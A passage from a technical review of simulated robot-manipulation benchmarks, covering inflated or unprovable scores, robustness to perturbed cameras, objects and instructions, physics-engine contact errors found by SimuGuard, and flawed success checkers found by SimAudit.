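| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 18.8% | 79.2% |

On LIBERO, the probe averages 97.6%, the same as the 1.73-billion-parameter policy from Chen and colleagues. This figure is somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the probe during training and reported whichever scored best on the test. The final versions averaged 95.1%, still far above the average of about 76% for OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters.

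In the LIBERO paper, Liu, Zhu and colleagues replaced the text of each instruction with a label such as "Task 5" and found no significant change in learning. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't show that a policy understands language.

Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone could pass by memorising the answers. Good drivers pass it too, so a pass doesn't show whether someone can drive. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that high-scoring policies lack skill, and they consider these benchmarks useful for debugging and for comparing versions of one's own policy.

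### Gains too small to prove

Papers often announce a new best score that beats the old one by a fraction of a point. Jiang and colleagues asked how many of these gains the published numbers can prove. Suppose an old and a new policy attempt the same 500 runs of a LIBERO suite. Let b be the number of runs that only the new policy completes, and a the number that only the old one completes. The test statistic is roughly

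Z ≈ (b − a) / √(a + b),

and the gain is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. The full test works task by task, which changes Z slightly.

If the old policy scores 97.0% and the new one 98.4%, the new one leads by seven runs. If it completes every run the old one did plus seven more, then b = 7, a = 0 and Z is about 2.6, so the gain is significant. But if the two policies fail on entirely different runs, then b = 15, a = 8 and Z is about 1.5, so the gain is not significant. Most papers publish only the two percentages, which fit both cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore called a gain provably significant only if it would be significant in every case that fits the published scores.

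On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claims of a new best score passed. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but the published scores are not enough to prove it.

On some LIBERO suites, the standard test can no longer prove that a new policy improves on the best one. The best score on LIBERO-Spatial is 99.8%, or one failure in 500 runs. Even a perfect score would lead by only one run, and a lead of one or two runs in 500 is never significant under the full test. On the other benchmarks, researchers could settle many of the open cases by publishing the outcome of every run, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. This is probably the easiest way to use failure records, because it needs no labels beyond success and failure.

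### Policies that fit the test too closely

In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always uses the same starting positions and angles. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions and angles at random from the training range, changed nothing else and reran three policies.

| Policy | Official positions | Random positions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
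| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 |

If the steps were independent, X-VLA's drop would mean that its failure rate per step rose from about 6% to about 15%. The random positions lie within the training range, so this differs from the problem that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO expose by changing scenes and instructions beyond the policy's training data. Some random layouts may be harder than the official one, which would account for part of the drop.

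The three policies lost similar proportions of their original scores (25%, 23% and 21%), and their order didn't change. The official positions therefore inflate CALVIN scores. Jiang and colleagues point out that the newer policies lost more in absolute terms, but three policies are weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had not memorised individual test cases. When the team generated new starting states for LIBERO with the official software, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. New instruction chains for CALVIN changed the scores by at most 0.11.

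In one SimplerEnv task, the robot stacks a green block on a yellow one. X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of runs under the official conditions but in only 31.3% when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. The training data does include stacked blocks, but the single fixed camera probably makes height hard to judge, so the policy may have learned to act as if every block sits on the table.

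### Where the training data came from

Policies tested on SimplerEnv usually train on the real-robot recordings in BridgeDataV2, so they have to cope with the difference between real and simulated scenes. But SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, and a team can avoid that difference by training on simulated scenes. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a policy can cope with it.

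For each of four tasks, Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator, deliberately shifting the objects by only about 2.5 mm from their test positions. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy on each task. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 test runs. X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and was trained on a broad mix of robot data, succeeded in 92 of 96.

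The small policies score practically the same, even though they would probably fail almost anywhere else. The problem doesn't arise in the same way on LIBERO, CALVIN or RoboCasa, where the supplied training data cover the test conditions or come close to them.

### Why RoboCasa fares better

RoboCasa's objects and kitchens vary much more than LIBERO's scenes, so a policy that has only learned where to move the arm is less likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues make this point about RoboTwin 2.0, where the probe also scores far below the best policies. The variation probably helps explain the 18.8% on RoboCasa too. Fewer papers report RoboCasa results, so successive best scores are further apart and gains are easier to prove. Gains will become harder to prove if the benchmark becomes more popular.

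The audit was also less thorough for RoboCasa. Jiang and colleagues did not rerun policies there with new object positions, so it is unknown from this work whether RoboCasa scores would drop as CALVIN's did. A low score for one small model also doesn't rule out a shortcut, especially since the RoboCasa probe used a smaller image network than the other probes. RoboCasa is still the best evidence of general skill among the three benchmarks, but partly because researchers have examined it less.

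### Settings that change a score

Scores can also change when the policy stays the same. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO on two computers with different processors. Tiny numerical differences appeared in all ten tasks, and in five they grew until the images and the robot's actions differed.

Choices that papers often leave out cause bigger changes in scores. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO. It succeeded in 71.2% of runs when it predicted a new action chunk every five steps and in 65.9% when it carried out all 50 steps of each chunk. A newer version of the physics software altered the starting scene of one task, and π0's successes on that task rose from 11 to 37 out of 50. These differences are larger than most of the gains that papers report on LIBERO, so comparing scores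 from two papers means little unless their settings match.

### How well each benchmark separates policies

Yang and colleagues also combined results from different benchmarks to compare policies that had never been run on the same one. They used 395,092 trials of 44 policies on LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots released in July 2026. The analysis does not include CALVIN or RoboCasa.

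Their method resembles chess ratings. Let P be the expected score of a policy on a task, with partial credit for some failed attempts. The model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = (μ + γ − β) / 173.7,

where μ is the policy's general capability, γ is how much better or worse it does on this benchmark than in general, and β is the difficulty of the task. All three are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A policy whose level, μ + γ, equals the difficulty of a task has an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 400 points raises this to 91%. The 25 policies that ran on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together, much as pupils who sit two exams make it possible to compare the exams.

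The results show large differences in how well the benchmarks tell policies apart:

| Benchmark | Difficulty of the median task | Tasks on which the best policy scores at least 50% | Trials per policy for a stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1024 | 100% | about 950 |
| SimplerEnv | 1471 | 100% | about 540 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, fixed scenes | 1524 | 100% | about 90 for both kinds of scene |
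| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 1932 | 96% | as above |
| RoboDojo | 2250 | 44% | about 60 |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of trials that reproduced nearly the full ranking (50% for LIBERO, 1% for RoboDojo) by the average number of trials per policy.

LIBERO needs so many trials because almost every run succeeds. The best policy on it has a level of 1834, which gives an expected score of about 99.1% on the median task. A policy 100 points better would reach about 99.5%, but that difference of two runs in 500 is too small to prove. On a RoboDojo task that matches a policy's level, the same gain would raise its expected score from 50% to 64%. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. Every benchmark in the analysis except RoboDojo meets this definition, and they forecast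 that RoboDojo will too around September 2027 if recent progress continues.

Yang and colleagues tested their scale by hiding all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicting them from its results elsewhere. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a simple guess based on how other policies did on the same tasks. This supports the scale as a whole, but the links between one-armed and two-armed benchmarks are weak. Predictions for RoboTwin 2.0 from a policy's LIBERO results alone were off by 12.9 points, compared with 10.1 for the simple guess.

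In an extreme case, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of LIBERO runs but almost never on RoboDojo, and it ranks 38th of the 44 policies in general capability. The version tested on LIBERO had been fine-tuned for that benchmark. Yang and colleagues treat versions of a model fine-tuned for different benchmarks as one policy, an assumption they need to compare benchmarks. The exact ranks depend on this assumption, but the gap between OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO and RoboDojo scores does not.

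## How well do robot policies cope when test conditions change?

A policy can score 99% on LIBERO by repeating familiar movements in familiar scenes. Robustness benchmarks test whether it still succeeds at tasks it can already do after one condition changes, such as the camera position or the wording of the instruction. Researchers call each controlled change a perturbation.

### How one task becomes many

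Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task as

T = (l, e, G), with e = (W, O, R₀).

Here l is the instruction, e is the environment and G is the success condition. The environment consists of the visual surroundings W, the objects O and their starting positions R₀. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, new wallpaper changes W, using a red cup instead of a blue one changes O, and starting the cup further left changes R₀. The goal stays the same, so the original success checker still works, and software can generate and score thousands of variants without anyone labelling them.

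LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. When it changes the task, it also changes the goal, for example by requiring a different object.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from the 40 tasks in the four usual LIBERO suites. For each suite and each of seven kinds of change they generated 500 variants, or 14,000 in total. They ran several policies on these, removed the variants that all or most of the policies solved, and balanced the rest. This left 10,030 variants:

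| Kind of change | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and direction of the fixed camera | 1,599 |
| Robot start | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 1,550 |
| Language | Instruction, with added detail or indirect descriptions | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 1,076 |
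| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target object | 1,525 |

The filter made the benchmark slightly harder than a random sample of changes. With a moved camera, for example, π0 succeeded in 15.8% of the original variants and 13.8% of the final ones.

The overall score also depends on how a team averages its results. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) run each variant once and weight all variants equally, so categories with more variants count for more. Other teams take the unweighted mean of the seven category scores. The two methods give 84.4% and 85.2% for the same π0.5 results, so a lead of less than a point between two papers means little.

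### The first results, in October 2025

π0 succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO runs, but in only 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% from a changed starting pose. Fei and colleagues call such perturbations modest. That fits a camera turned by 2 degrees, but their range also includes cameras at twice the original distance and cameras moved up to 75 degrees around the scene.

Changes in light and background lowered success rates less, partly because many policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. When the team blacked out all images, success fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs. The wrist camera also helped with viewpoint changes. When the team moved the fixed camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

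Rewording the instruction lowered the ten tested policies' success by 25.3 points on average, less than most other changes did. The policies may have understood the new wording or ignored it altogether, so the team ran two more tests. They first gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on LIBERO-Object but fell considerably on the long tasks. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object.

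Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task with a bottle of salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty place where it usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the robot took the soup. The robot moved in nearly the same way when given the instruction "xxx" as when given the real instruction.

The swapped target gives the best evidence of these tests, because a request for another object in the scene has a clear right answer and the policies got it wrong. The missing bottle and the meaningless instruction give weaker evidence, because no demonstration shows what to do in either case, so a policy had no way to learn to stop.

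Zhou and colleagues also measured how far they could move an object before success rates fell sharply. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, presumably metres. π0.5 sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units.

### A year later

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a VLA with 2.4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, the policy scores 99.4% on LIBERO. Without further training (zero-shot), it scores 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, which are perturbed versions of LIBERO.

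| LIBERO-Plus | π0 | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot start | 6.0% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Language | 58.8% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Light | 85.0% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Noise | 79.0% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Layout | 68.9% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from broader pretraining. CogACT2 learned from about 9,800 hours of demonstrations on many real and simulated robots, from videos of human hands, and from 24 million still images for which software computed suitable robot movements. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning the policy on plain RoboTwin 2.0 scenes and testing it in randomised ones. Pretraining raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, to 74.0%.

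The result is therefore zero-shot only in the sense that CogACT2 was not trained on the LIBERO-Plus variants. Its training data did include many other cameras, rooms and robots. The result is still fair, since training on broad data is a legitimate way to make a policy robust.

Policies with nearly equal LIBERO scores can differ widely in robustness. OpenWAM-α and UniWAM, two recent world action models, score 99.3% and 99.2% on LIBERO, but 69.2% and 92.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Most of the gap comes from runs with moved cameras, where OpenWAM-α succeeds 33.8% of the time, and runs with noisy images, where it succeeds 39.8% of the time.

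### Changes that remain hard

LIBERO-PRO shows much less progress. π0.5, which was already available in 2025, averages 58.6% there, only 4.6 points below CogACT2.

| LIBERO-PRO | X-VLA | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of objects | 79.0% | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| Positions | 0.8% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Wording | 96.8% | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| Task | 6.8% | 25.3% | 33.5% |
| Average | 45.8% | 58.6% | 63.2% |

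The average leaves out changed surroundings, which Liang and colleagues and other teams skip because they consider that part of the benchmark unstable.

A high success rate on reworded instructions is weak evidence that a policy understands instructions, because a policy that ignores them would also pass. X-VLA succeeds in 96.8% of runs when the instruction is reworded, but in 6.8% when it asks for something different. CogACT2 does clearly better on changed tasks, but still succeeds in only 33.5% of runs.

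The 32.7% for changed positions is compatible with CogACT2's 90.2% for layout on LIBERO-Plus because the layout category mixes scenes where the target has moved with scenes that only contain extra objects. In 2025, Fei and colleagues found that extra objects did little harm to several policies, while moving the target did a lot. LIBERO-PRO probably also moves objects further than LIBERO-Plus does. The position score is the better guide for robots that will have to find things in new places.

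Combined changes are another weak point. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, 2,000 times per pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without any change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, then

s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% in ordinary runs, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with noisy images, so this rule would predict about 47% with both changes together. In the experiment, scores under pairs of changes were consistently lower than the rule predicts. LIBERO-Plus changes one thing at a time, so its scores probably overstate how well a policy would do in a new room, where the camera, the light and the table may all be different.

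### Training on perturbed data

Some teams train a policy on perturbed scenes before testing it on LIBERO-Plus. In *ZimaBlue*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same world action model with and without this training. It averaged 86.7% zero-shot and 92.0% after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set.

| Kind of change | Zero-shot | After training on perturbed data | In the training set? |
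|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 58.1% | 95.4% | Yes |
| Robot start | 88.9% | 81.1% | No |
| Language | 91.5% | 88.8% | Yes |
| Light | 98.0% | 98.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.5% | 99.2% | Yes |
| Noise | 93.1% | 96.5% | Yes |
| Layout | 86.1% | 84.3% | Extra objects only |

The camera accounts for almost all of the gain, because the gains and losses under the other six changes nearly cancel out. The last column helps explain these results. Fei and colleagues made the training set by replaying the actions from LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. Replayed actions still work when the light or the camera changes, but they usually fail when the arm or the target starts somewhere else. The training set therefore has no changed starting poses or moved targets, and training on it didn't help with either.

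A zero-shot score estimates how well a policy copes with changes it wasn't trained on. A score after training on perturbed data shows whether the policy can learn to handle a known list of changes, and the test cases are often close to the training cases. In the LIBERO-Plus training set, for instance, the camera angles differ from the test angles by only 5 degrees. An engineer who expects people to bump the camera should train for it and would want this second score. But it is poor evidence about changes that aren't on the list, and the two kinds of score shouldn't be ranked together.

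### Faults in the robot's hardware

A fault can also affect the robot without changing the scene. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and altered the robot's set-up in 11 ways, each at five levels of severity. Some changes are visible in the images, such as a turned camera or a shifted robot base, while others are not, such as a controller that carries out every movement 20% too strongly. To keep the tests fair, the team checked that at least one policy, or a controller given information about the fault, could solve each condition.

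Eight policies together succeeded in 93.2% of ordinary runs. When test conditions changed, success fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% across five levels of increasing severity. Turning a camera by 2 degrees, for example, counts as the mildest level, and turning it by 25 degrees counts as the most severe. Small everyday drift therefore lowers success only slightly, at least when only one thing drifts. Moving the fixed camera did the most damage, roughly halving success at the middle level.

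LIBERO-RIG also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues had trained on their perturbed data. It outscored the ordinary version by 17, 20 and 5 points on the three changes to the fixed camera. On the other eight changes, including a twisted wrist camera, the two versions scored within 2 points of each other.

How a policy expresses its movements affects how well it copes with faults that don't show up in the camera images. Most of the tested policies command small steps, such as "1 cm to the left". If the robot's calibration is off by some angle, every step goes in slightly the wrong direction and the errors can build up. X-VLA instead commands a target position, which probably lets the arm keep correcting towards it. Under calibration faults, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of runs, almost as often as without them, while π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 75.1%. When the cameras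 were moved, X-VLA succeeded in only 29.5% of runs and π0.5 in 74.2%, so an overall robustness score would hide the trade-off between them.

### Perturbing every input

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 perturbations at three severities to the images, the instruction, the robot's reading of its own position, the commands sent to the arm, and the scene. Each perturbed run has a matching clean run with the same task and random seed, so if only the perturbed run fails, the perturbation is the likely cause. This is an easy way to obtain failure records with a probable cause, which ordinary rollouts rarely provide.

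Seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs and in 39.7% to 62.7% of perturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view was the worst perturbation, with the policies keeping on average 32.7% of their clean success rate. They kept 47.7% when commands reached the arm late, but 70.2% when some commands never arrived.

Average scores hide some near-total failures. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its clean success rate when an instruction contained distracting text, compared with about two thirds for typing errors and vague wording. Rankings also changed. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both scored 95.0% in clean runs, but 49.7% and 57.4% respectively in perturbed ones.

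LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG report conflicting results on how errors in the reported position of the robot's hand affect policies. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees, saw practically no effect, and concluded that policies locate the arm mainly from camera images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, similar errors left every policy with at most 51% of its clean success rate. Both teams tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The size of the errors, or the software connecting each policy to the simulator, may explain the difference. Until someone runs both tests with the same set-up, it would be unwise to assume that a policy can do without accurate position readings.

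### Does simulated robustness predict real performance?

In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared success rates in simulation with those on real robots. Their benchmark has more than 230,000 indoor scenes, and the VLAs they tested had learned mainly from real-robot data. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated and real success was R = 0.96. The rank correlation was 0.98, meaning that a policy that did better in simulation nearly always did better on the real robot.

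This is good evidence that simulation can rank policies, but it doesn't show that simulated and real success rates match. Suppose three policies succeed in 30%, 60% and 90% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, although each policy's simulated success rate is three times its real one. The correlation also doesn't show that a policy whose success rate drops ten points when the camera is moved in simulation would drop ten points in reality. Testing that would require running the same perturbations in simulation and on real robots.

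Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CogACT2 on 64 hours of data from an AGIBOT G1, a two-armed robot, and had it pick up and place objects in real-world tests. It succeeded in 93.3% of runs in the "seen" setting, where the objects and tablecloths had appeared in the training data but in other combinations and layouts. The success rate was 60.0% in the "unseen" setting, where the objects and tablecloths were new. The stage-by-stage percentages are consistent with 9 successes in 15 unseen trials. With so few trials, the true success rate in the unseen setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

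Liang and colleagues gave three other policies the same training data and the same real tests. Two of the three also have LIBERO-Plus scores:

| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | Real, seen | Real, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.4% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| InternW0-Δ | 92.8% | 83.3% | 20.0% |
| CogACT2 | 94.6% | 93.3% | 60.0% |

The policies rank in roughly the same order in simulation and on the robot, as Kim and colleagues' correlation would suggest, but the gaps between them differ greatly in size. InternW0-Δ trails CogACT2 by 1.8 points on LIBERO-Plus and by 40 points with unseen objects. The robot, the tasks and the training data all differ from LIBERO's, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them is responsible. Still, a score of 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus does not predict success with new objects on a real robot.

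ZimaBlue's real tests more closely resemble LIBERO-Plus because they also changed the light and the background. Wu and colleagues tested the same main network on LIBERO-Plus and, after training it on real-robot data, on a real arm. In simulation it scored 98.0% with changed light and 91.5% with changed backgrounds. On the real arm it succeeded in 36 of 40 runs (90%) on four tasks under standard conditions, but in only 12 of 40 (30%) on perturbed versions of them, a drop far too large to be chance. The real tests were harder in one respect, because they combined extra objects with either glare and flashing lights or an unfamiliar tablecloth. Adding a smaller, faster network that reacts to the newest images raised the perturbed result to 23 of 40, so some of the failures probably happened because the robot corrected its movements too late.

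## What do a benchmark's success and failure labels miss?

A simulated benchmark labels each rollout only as a success or a failure. The label can be wrong because of an error in the simulator or the success checker. It can also be correct but incomplete, as when a robot puts a cup on the shelf after slamming it into the cupboard door. Both problems carry over into any failure dataset built from the labels.

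### Failures that the simulator caused

One task in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, is to place a can in a basket. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which LingBot-VA, a world action model, put the can inside the basket and let go. Within 4 milliseconds, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

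RoboTwin uses the physics engine PhysX, which checks for overlapping objects every 4 ms and pushes them apart within one such step. In this task, PhysX reported overlaps between the can and the thin basket wall with a median depth of 21.5 mm, but when the team traced these contacts, the can and the wall were typically 15 mm apart. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in one step takes a speed of about 5.4 m/s, enough to throw the can out of the basket.

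The false overlaps come from a single constant. To measure the distance between two shapes, PhysX works with triangles and ignores those it treats as too thin to use. If u and v are two sides of a triangle in metres, version 5.3.1 ignores it when

|u × v|² ≤ 2⁻²³.

This limit doesn't scale with the size of the objects. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm falls below it, and the basket wall is made of pieces about that size. PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead. With that value, all 20 false contacts the team traced disappeared, while four real ones remained.

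### How SimuGuard finds these errors

Zhou and colleagues found the problem with SimuGuard, a program that runs alongside a benchmark's own evaluation code. It works in four steps.

1. It records every physics step, including the commands to the robot, the position and velocity of each object, and all contacts.
2. It flags motion that nothing in the scene explains. An object qualifies if it has just touched something and suddenly speeds up. SimuGuard then rules out gravity: an object that has fallen a height h should reach a speed of about √(2gh), so the event counts only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast. It also rules out objects that moved because the robot pushed their container.
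3. It replays the run by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded commands from the beginning. The replay has to match the recording exactly, because otherwise a different outcome in the next step could be due to chance.
4. It replays the run again with one solver setting changed. To correct scores, the team limited the speed at which PhysX pushes the ejected object out of an overlap to 1 m/s, from 0.1 s before the event to 0.2 s after it. The benchmark's own checker then judges the new outcome.

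In five RoboTwin tasks, the robot places objects in a basket or stacks bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained a contact error. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. HyVLA, a VLA, failed ten times on the five tasks, and six of those failures contained a contact error.

An error during a run doesn't always cause the run to fail. LingBot-VA also succeeded in 19 runs that had a contact error, because a can sometimes lands back in the basket. As a control, the team applied the speed limit to 133 runs that had no error, and no outcome changed.

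The errors also affect which starting states a policy is tested from, because RoboTwin uses only those in which a scripted demonstration succeeds. In the can task, the script failed from 22 starting states, and 16 of those failures contained a contact error. With the speed limit, the script succeeded from 13 of those 16 states.

### Four ways to correct the score

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 runs on the five tasks, or 83.1%. A contact error occurred in 59 of the 260 runs (40 failures and 19 successes). If all 59 would have failed without the error, the policy would have had 216 − 19 = 197 successes, or 75.8%. If all 59 would have succeeded, it would have had 216 + 40 = 256, or 98.5%. The corrected score lies between these bounds, provided that SimuGuard didn't miss any run in which an error decided the outcome.

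Each scoring rule picks a point by making a further assumption:

| Rule | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | Every ejection was the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay affected runs with the speed limit | The policy would have taken the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Drop affected runs | They were as hard as the others | 98.0% | 95.6% |
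| Do new runs with the limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

In the replays, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 affected failures became successes, but 10 of its 19 affected successes became failures. The recorded actions can't adapt to the new situation. If the policy originally reached for a can that had flown onto the table, the arm repeats that movement in the replay, even though the can is still in the basket. The limit also lasts only 0.3 s, so a later ejection can still make the run fail. When the team kept the limit on for all objects until the end, 32 of the 40 failures became successes and the score rose to 91.9%.

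Dropping the affected runs gives a much higher score because it removes nearly all the failures but few successes, leaving 197 successes in 201 runs. Keeping the limit on throughout new runs can instead lower the score, because it also changes ordinary contacts. LingBot-VA's success rate at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50% with the limit on.

The choice of rule changes which policy looks better. HyVLA leads by 6.9 points with the original labels, but LingBot-VA leads by 2.4 points when the affected runs are left out.

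Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their main estimate, but new runs in a repaired engine give a better one. With the corrected constant, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 89 of 100 in the original engine, and no run contained an engine error. HyVLA rose from 269 to 290 successes in 300 runs. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed (719 successes in 780 runs, compared with 721 in the original engine). The replay score therefore probably understates how much the errors lowered LingBot-VA's success rate.

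The team also ran five policies on a real robot. The rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 with the original engine and 0.97 with the repaired one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each policy had only 30 real runs, and the top four succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of them, so a few different outcomes would have changed the order.

### Fewer contact errors on LIBERO and RoboCasa

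LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that removes overlaps between objects gradually over several steps. In a stress test, Zhou and colleagues placed RoboTwin's can in 300 positions in its basket, nearly all overlapping the basket's wall or floor. The can flew out in 91% of cases with PhysX and 5% with MuJoCo.

SimuGuard found contact errors in 2 of 400 runs by π0.5 on LIBERO and in 5 of 300 runs by XR-1, another VLA, on RoboCasa. No object moved faster than 1.6 m/s. Dropping these runs raises π0.5's score only from 95.2% to 95.5% and XR-1's only from 61.7% to 62.7%.

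Another flaw in LIBERO is harmless. In 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states, objects begin partly inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the policy starts. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the runs that began this way and in 94.8% of the others.

A person still needs to check SimuGuard's flags. On the RoboTwin can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events to be physically implausible. On RoboDojo and RoboLab, two other benchmarks that use PhysX, only 30% and 26% of flagged runs contained a real error.

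### Checkers that disagree with the instruction

Even when the physics is right, the success checker can mislabel the outcome. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

SimAudit uses a language model to compare each instruction with the checker's code and propose up to four situations that the checker would misjudge. The model then writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the unmodified checker on it. A separate vision-language model receives images of the scene, the instruction and the verdict, but not the code, and judges whether the verdict is wrong. Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the image check and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained.

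| Benchmark | False successes | Missed successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | The robot should shake a bottle but passes by lifting it 3 cm |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | A digit 8 fails if it is upside down, although it looks the same |

Many of RoboTwin's defects arise because its checkers read the last command sent to the gripper, not the position of the fingers. A robot holding a computer mouse 21 cm above a stand passes as soon as it receives the command to open. Another run fails even though the cup stands correctly on its coaster, because the gripper's opening command was 0.7 and the checker requires more than 0.8.

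Some of the false successes are just premature. In ten cases, the checker reported success while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues let the simulation continue, the object ended up in the right place every time. Only a policy that would have let go of the object deserves credit, but the recorded run looks the same for a policy that would have stopped while still holding it.

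The team then repaired the checkers, required each success to last one second, and scored the same rollouts with both the original and repaired checkers. On RoboTwin, all five policies lost 2.7 to 3.9 points. On RoboCasa365, four policies lost 1.5 to 3.8 points and two were unaffected. On RoboDojo, all six gained 0.9 to 9.1 points. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo tests covered only tasks with known defects, so the effect on a full benchmark score would be smaller. The repairs didn't change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks.

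Individual tasks changed much more. On a RoboTwin task where the robot has to press a bell, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% with the repaired checker and π0.5 lost all of its successes, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. The original checker accepts a press when the simulator reports contact, which it can do across a gap of up to 2 cm. This matches a RoboTwin setting described by Zhou and colleagues, which gives each shape a 10 mm margin within which the engine registers contacts. A failure detector trained on the original checker's labels would therefore learn to count hovering above the bell as a successful press.

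Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects, but nobody knows how many SimAudit missed. Some of the missed successes count as successes only if the instruction is read literally. In one task, the instruction is to pick up two bottles, but the checker also requires them to end up at the centre of the table. The designers may have intended this requirement, but a policy can't learn it from the instruction.

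SimAudit did not cover LIBERO, but Song and colleagues cite an earlier manual audit that covered it and several other benchmarks. That audit found 22 bugs in total, and its examples include tasks that a robot can pass without grasping anything.

### Scoring how a robot succeeded

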